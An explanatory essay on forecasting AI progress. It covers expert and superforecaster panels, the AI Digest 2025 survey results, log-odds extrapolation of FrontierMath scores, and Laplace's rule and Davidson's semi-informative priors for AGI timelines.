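The forecast for AI at work shows how revising a starting figure can change how accurate a prediction looks. The institute had told panelists that AI assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024, based on an early version of a paper. A later version gave a range whose midpoint was 4.1%. Panelists who answered 4% were therefore predicting that the share would double from the 2% they were given. If the outcome of 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by about 40%. The 4% forecast, which looks too low in the table, would then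 have overestimated the rate of growth.

Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both the eight-hour question and AGI, although in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress. Their median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming that AGI, by the institute's demanding definition, arrives this century. Superforecasters also changed their minds more during the panel's first year. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

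### A forecast of a vote

In their first release, Murphy and colleagues misreported one of the panel's most quoted results. The institute had described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The release presented these figures as the chance of each scenario.

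A critic objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is almost certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who thinks 30% is only slightly more likely than not, so the answer doesn't show how confident either panelist is.

One of the report's authors at first defended the probability wording. He argued that using the panel's later opinion as a proxy for the truth made it possible to reward good answers to a question with no objective test. But in December 2025 the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters because readers had taken the original figure to mean a nearly one-in-four chance that, by 2030, AI would write prize-worthy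 novels and outperform any human software engineer.

The critic also thought the slowest scenario was too ambitious, because it included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. Someone who expected less progress still had to choose it. The author replied that "best matching" covered such cases, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

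The panel's AGI question also depends on a future vote, but respondents estimate the chance of a majority, so an answer of 80% is a probability. That answer is still a forecast of how panelists will vote, and they could disagree about whether a given system meets the definition.

### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, invited people to forecast the following year. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 participants found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The participants were therefore far from typical of AI researchers or the public.

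| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
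| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting values, the second is from after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened shortly after the survey opened. On RE-Bench, the code that models start from scores 0 and human experts score 1.

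The group was almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath and seven points too high on SWE-bench. Its OSWorld forecast was almost 13 points too low. Epoch AI originally called that forecast fairly close, based on an outcome of 66.3% that it later corrected to 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench. Some participants had argued that the benchmark was hard but had not extended its past trend. Others had thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of looking dangerous.

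A separate group of 22 people on Metaculus answered the same FrontierMath question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* Their latest estimate was 42.4%, also very close. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts as new results appear, so this was probably easier than committing to a number at the start of the year.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. The last forecast was the least accurate because many participants doubted that models could give non-experts real help with such weapons.

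The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the starting value was again outdated. The $4.7 billion that participants saw used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the companies' combined revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure participants saw, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Roughly half of the proportional error therefore came from the old figure and the rest from growth of almost fivefold, which few people had expected. Some participants may also have confused annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with the year's total, but few of their written explanations point to this.

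The forecasters overestimated public concern, though, expecting it to reach more than three times its actual level. Epoch suspects that many of them just picked a small round number. Those who forecast over 5% often expected job losses or safety fears to attract attention, which had not yet happened.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, though the difference could be chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks, and that this would "naively" suggest the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030. But the people with later dates were about as accurate as those with earlier ones, which is a good reason to resist that inference. Two people can expect the same test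 scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what matters.

Individual results reflect a little better on the advocates of early dates. Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th (Jonas Vollmer), 16th and 41st (Daniel Kokotajlo) of 413 ranked participants. Vollmer had his worst result on SWE-bench and the other two had theirs on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. The ranking covers one year of closely related questions, so luck may have affected it a lot.

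### Extending the FrontierMath trend

The FrontierMath results can also be used to test trend extrapolation. Percentages are hard to extend in a straight line, because they can't pass 100% and equal gains in points are not equal progress. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p), avoid both problems. They are zero at a score of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no upper limit. Adding the same amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor.

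FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025:

- A score of 2% gives odds of 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204, and log-odds of −3.89.
- A score of 40.7% gives odds of 0.407 / 0.593 = 0.686, and log-odds of −0.38.
- The increase is 3.51. Another equal increase in 2026 would bring the log-odds to about 3.14, which is a score of 96%.

The result is very different if the year starts from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 just days later. The log-odds then rose only from −1.15 to −0.38, and repeating that increase gives 60%. The table compares both starting points with simply adding the same number of percentage points again:

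| Starting score | Forecast for the end of 2026, adding equal points | Forecast for the end of 2026, adding equal log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The 96% forecast looks excellent in hindsight, since the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. But a forecaster at the end of 2025 had no firm reason to prefer starting from 2%. Someone who considered o3 a one-off jump could reasonably have left it out and predicted 60%. Averaging the two forecasts on the log-odds scale gives 85%, which would still have been much closer to the actual score than most people's forecasts.

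The benchmark also changed during the year. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so fixing the errors can raise scores without any improvement in the models. Some of the rise from 40.7% to 94% may have come from these corrections, and a forecaster who extended the 2025 trend could not have allowed for them.

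## Base rates for predicted breakthroughs

A base rate lets someone forecast a breakthrough without relying on anyone's judgement of AI. A standard rule gives a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years, based only on the fact that seventy years of research have not produced it. A more careful version gives about 5%. Both figures leave out everything people have learned about AI systems' capabilities, so by late 2026 they are more useful as a starting point than as a finished forecast.

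### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's answer to AGI, which it defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

The method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI. At the start, every value of p from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely. The rest is short:

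- For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Its average over all values of p is 1 / (n + 1).
- In the same way, the average chance of n + m failures in a row is 1 / (n + m + 1).
- Once n trials have failed, the chance that the next m also fail is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).
- The chance of success within those m trials is what remains, m / (n + m + 1).

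If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a trial, there have been 70 failed trials by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/72, or 1.4%, and the chance within ten years is 10/81, or 12%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. These figures assume that AGI has not already arrived, which a minority of researchers dispute.

The rule also applies to narrower breakthroughs. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting, the main obstacle to continual learning, more than 35 years ago. Setting n to 35 gives a chance of a solution of about 3% in the next year, 12% within five years and 22% within ten. By this standard, Sholto Douglas was very bold to expect a satisfying solution during 2026, and even Patel's forecast of human-level learning in five to ten years looks early.

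The estimate depends on when the count begins. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. That leaves 26 failures and raises the ten-year chance of AGI from 12% to 27%.

### A more realistic starting chance

In 1956, with no failures yet, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have thought that absurd. These high starting odds also make the rule's estimates for later years too high.

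The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts. The chance of AGI within the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. This effect shrinks as failures accumulate. For the ten years after 2026, trials of a month, a year or two years all give between 12% and 13%.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year chance instead of accepting 50%. If that chance is 1/N, the chance of success within m years, after n failures, becomes m / (N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. From the end of 2026, the results are:

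| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Davidson prefers a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. A second setting controls how strongly each failure counts. The table uses his usual value for this setting, and switching to other values he finds plausible changes the results much less than changing the first-year chance does.

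The model gives little support to the sceptics' common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long and failed. Someone who initially put the yearly chance at 1 in 300 already expected a long wait, so seventy years of failure lower their estimate only to 1 in 370. Only someone who believed from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries would get a very low chance for the next decade.

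The years without AGI count heavily against optimists. Davidson starts by giving equal weight to a 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI in the first year, then adjusts the weights according to how well each fits 64 years without AGI. The weight on 1 in 10 falls from a third to 7%, while the weight on 1 in 1,000 rises to 56%.

### Where the starting chance comes from

To choose the first-year chance, Davidson used four reference classes:

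| Past cases | First-year chance they suggest | How informative he finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | At least 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
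| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The most relevant reference class has poor data. Davidson lists 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out projects that failed. He allows for this in the lower of his two estimates, which corresponds to a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years of trying.

For the class of transformative technologies, he assumes that two developments in history had an effect comparable to AGI's and allows that the true number may be zero. The third class is a check on the method, which would be too generous if it implied that several world-changing inventions were due every decade.

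The conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts examined how long notable conjectures, not chosen for difficulty, took to settle, and found that an open one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. At that rate, half would still be open after about 118 years. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI, which is why Davidson puts this class last.

He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. This matters because the final answer is almost proportional to the first-year chance when that chance is low.

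### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. With Laplace's 50% chance of success on the first trial, counting each researcher's year of work as one trial instead raised the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, from 20% to 71%. The chance rises because, in a fast-growing field, the next few years will contain as many trials as several past decades.

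A commenter on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines* makes a related argument about people interested in when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, half of all such people live within one doubling time of AGI's arrival, which is less than seven years at 11% annual growth. But anyone in an earlier period of similar growth could have reasoned the same way, and would have been wrong.

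Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as a trial. This reflects his uncertainty about whether AGI needs ten times or a thousand times as much research as people have done. It also allows for diminishing returns, because a year of work adds a smaller percentage to a larger total.

He then asks whether AI research has grown unusually fast. US research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. At those rates, one calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 new ones. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the formula gives 40 / 498, or 8%, compared with 4% using calendar years.

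For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the amount used for the largest training run. To compare this with research, Davidson uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for one image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. On this scale, each tenfold increase in computing power counts as about 11 ordinary years.

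These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computing power is high partly because he gives half the weight to models that count trials only from the recent point when computers first matched estimates of what the brain can do. Combining the three kinds of trial, and giving a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, he puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. His central figure for 2100 is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

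Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It had not, so 4.6% is the most suitable of his numbers for a reader in late 2026.

One of his inputs, the growth in training spending, has already turned out too low. His conservative scenario had the most expensive training run costing $100 million by 2036, up from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. The leaked figure for GPT-4 was $63 million in 2023, so measured in doublings, spending covered 85% of that 16-year rise in about three years. In this model, faster spending brings AGI nearer by adding trials in future years, but it also means that more trials have already failed, which lowers the estimated chance that each future trial succeeds.

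### Must the chance be constant?

Commenters on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, argued over the model's central assumption that each trial has the same chance of success. One called this "obvious nonsense" because inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried. This critic thought an invention is practically impossible until its prerequisites exist and becomes almost inevitable soon afterwards.

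Another commenter used the same invention to defend the assumption. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments until one worked, and his later attempts were no more likely to succeed than his earlier ones. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer history. Someone had patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years before him, and dozens of designs already worked, though not well.

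The critic has the better account of the history, but the objection changes the forecast less than one might expect. Davidson also tried a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements. Its chance of success is very low in the early years and then rises. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century of research the same and got these results for 2036:

| Achievements needed | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 |
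|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 6.9% |

The results are close because the model contains no information about how many achievements remain. Under its assumptions, the last one might come next year. Forecasters should give a lower chance if they know that many are missing, and a higher one if they know that most are in place.

The model's most serious limit is that it ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. It gives the same estimate whether the best system is GPT-3 or GPT-6.2 Astra, provided that neither is AGI and that research and computing have grown by the same amount in both cases. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI, but in late 2026 it could make them too low.

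### Grading old technology forecasts

A more direct base rate would be the share of past technology forecasts that came true. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also published Davidson's report, describes its search for systematic checks of forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. It found a few, including Fye and others (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018), and paid for a follow-up to the first, which Mullins completed in 2018. It concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

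Some of the old forecasts are precise enough to grade. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Another, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, when it was about 370. Both count as hits if an error of 5% is acceptable, but as misses if the limit is 2%. A study's hit rate can therefore change a lot with the tolerance it uses.

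Both forecasts were about quantities with long records and steady growth. Predictions of new technology were often much vaguer. In 1964 forecasters expected automation to advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess computer might meet that description, or it might be that nothing built by 2000 did. Others expected a central store of data "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this prediction in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

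Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers who tried to grade it found two sources, but neither had a figure for that year, so they had to do some guessing.

Forecasts that are too vague to grade make a base rate much less certain. Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 40 came true, 30 failed and 30 were too vague to judge. The hit rate is 57% among the 70 with a clear result. If the vague ones had been specific, the rate for all 100 could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. Vague forecasts may also differ from precise ones, because people who are unsure how something will happen tend to describe it loosely.

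Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and few can be compared with random guessing. The comparison is simple when a question has fixed answers. For example, a random guess about whether a president will still be in office on a certain date is right half the time. The comparison is much harder for a prediction that some device will exist by 2000. Fye and Mullins both compared forecasts with random guessing, but Open Philanthropy did not find their comparisons convincing.

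The best evidence on how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead comes from politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for periods of one to 25 years and reported the first results in 2005. Forecasts of about three to five years were less accurate than those of one or two, and closer to chance. Open Philanthropy found this drop smaller than people often imply when they cite it as proof that nobody can see five years ahead. Very few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Tetlock's later and better-known tournaments mostly used questions that resolved within six months, so they provide little evidence about long-range forecasts.

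Because of these problems, a figure such as "40% of predicted breakthroughs arrive on time" would not be a reliable base rate for AI. The same problems weaken the popular claim that long-range technology forecasts nearly always fail. That claim usually rests on a few famous mistakes, and a defender of such forecasts could easily list a few equally impressive successes.

### Trends that lasted and trends that could not

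Forecasts that extend measured trends have a better record than predictions of inventions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, an engineer at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several properties of computer chips and noticed that the number of transistors on a chip followed a smooth curve. Extending the curve worked so well that the industry used it in its official planning. The trend may therefore have stayed regular partly because companies worked to keep up with it.

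Such a trend can last for decades. By Davidson's figures, the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, halving about every 21 months on average. He expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036, a slower pace that means halving about every 29 months.

Sarma and colleagues find that trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, help predict progress in AI. This fits the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters failed to beat simple extrapolation overall.

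But some trends cannot continue for long. Davidson notes that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If the cost grew tenfold every two years from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, one training run would cost $460 trillion by 2036, several times the world's annual economic output. A forecaster in 2020 could be certain that this trend would end, but not when it would end.

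Laplace's rule can give a rough estimate of how likely a trend is to break within a given period. Epoch AI's capability index has kept its current pace since about April 2024, or roughly 30 months. If each month is a trial in which the trend might break, the chance of a break in the next 12 months is 12/43, or 28%. Over ten years it is 120/151, or 79%.

Davidson warns against using the rule this way without thought. A building that has stood for one month will probably last far longer than another month, because most buildings do. The rule would also have been too pessimistic about computing. In 1966, after ten years of falling prices, it would have given even odds that the trend would end by 1977, and prices were still falling in 2020.

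A break in the trend can also be an acceleration, as the most recent one in Epoch's index was in 2024. METR's findings at Anthropic may be early evidence of another acceleration.

### Choosing the reference class

An AI forecast can belong to several reference classes, and which one a forecaster chooses may determine the prediction. Someone who sees AGI as one more predicted breakthrough will expect delay, because AI's pioneers expected it far too soon and later predictors often put it a convenient 15 to 25 years away. Someone who sees AI as a set of measured trends will expect the recent pace to continue, while someone who compares it with exponential trends in general will remember that many of them levelled off.

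Much of the conflict disappears once each class is matched with the question it can answer:

| Reference class | Question it helps to answer | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a research field is trying to build | Will AGI exist by the end of 2036? | About 5%, using Davidson's central inputs |
| Recent measured trends in AI | How much will the best score on Epoch's index rise in a year? | About 14 points |
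| Rapid trends, including those that ended | Will the index's current pace change within a year? Within ten? | 28% and 79%, using Laplace's rule |

These answers are compatible. A person can expect the index to rise by 14 points next year, doubt that the same pace will last ten years, and give AGI a low chance by 2036. People go wrong when they use a reference class to answer a question it does not fit. They might cite Simon's failed prediction from 1965 as a reason to expect no improvement in next year's coding scores, or treat a steady rise in coding scores as enough to establish that AGI is close.

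The risk of a break in the trend hardly matters for a one-year forecast. Suppose Epoch's index has a 72% chance of rising by the usual 14 points and a 28% chance of rising by only 10.5 because its pace halves midway through the year. The average is 13 points, which is close to simple extrapolation and far from no change. Over ten years a break is likely, and the forecast depends mostly on when it comes and in which direction. The length of the forecast period is therefore a good guide to how much weight each reference class deserves.

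Narrowing a reference class can make it more relevant but leave less data. Systems trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers are a closer match for today's models than "technology since 1800", but their record covers only a few years and a few companies. Davidson faced the same trade-off when his best data were about conjectures and his most relevant cases were a short list of successes. He used several classes so that no single one determined his answer. This makes a forecast less sensitive to one bad comparison, but the forecaster must still use judgement to weight the classes.

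### When specific evidence should replace a base rate

Davidson describes situations in which his method is of little use. If a company has announced the release date of its next phone, forecasters shouldn't estimate the date from the history of phones. If they can measure a project's progress and pace, they should extrapolate from those. Some events also give clear warning. Building a large city on Mars would take many visible steps, so until those steps begin, a forecaster can rule out such a city for the next few years, whatever the base rate.

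Forecasts of test scores clearly meet the condition about measured progress. Forecasts of AGI only partly meet it, because researchers can measure progress on benchmarks but disagree about how much of the progress needed for AGI those benchmarks measure.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how to combine a base rate with such disputed evidence. A forecaster estimates how many times more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming within ten years than if it were not, then multiplies the starting odds by that number. A chance of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Evidence ten times more likely if AGI is coming raises the odds to 0.53, which is a chance of 34%. Other combinations give:

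| Starting chance within ten years | Evidence 3 times more likely if AGI is coming | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 12% | 29% | 58% | 80% |

The starting chance still matters when the evidence is strong. The table also shows that much of the current disagreement is about the size of the multiplier. Someone who thinks record scores in mathematics could easily come decades before AGI should use a multiplier near 1 and stay close to the base rate, while someone who thinks such scores would be very surprising unless AGI were near should use a large one.

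Forecasters can easily count growth in computing power twice. Rapid growth already raises the result in the version of Davidson's model that counts computing trials, and a forecaster who starts from that version might raise it again because companies are building enormous data centres. The model leaves out what AI systems can do with the computing power, so that is new information.

A base rate also becomes less reliable when the process behind the past cases changes. AI Impacts' rate of 1 in 170 a year comes from conjectures that human mathematicians worked on. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open at the start of 2026. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year would be about 1 in 2,000, and lower still if these problems are harder than most. In autumn 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one,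 and Zvi reported a proof of another. If both are correct, the most likely explanation is that the old rate stopped applying once AI could search for proofs.

A forecaster in 2024 could have found evidence of this in the rising scores on FrontierMath and similar tests, which were specific, measured and recent, but not in the history of conjectures. No comparable series yet tracks progress on continual learning, so forecasts about it still have to rely more on how long the problem has gone unsolved.
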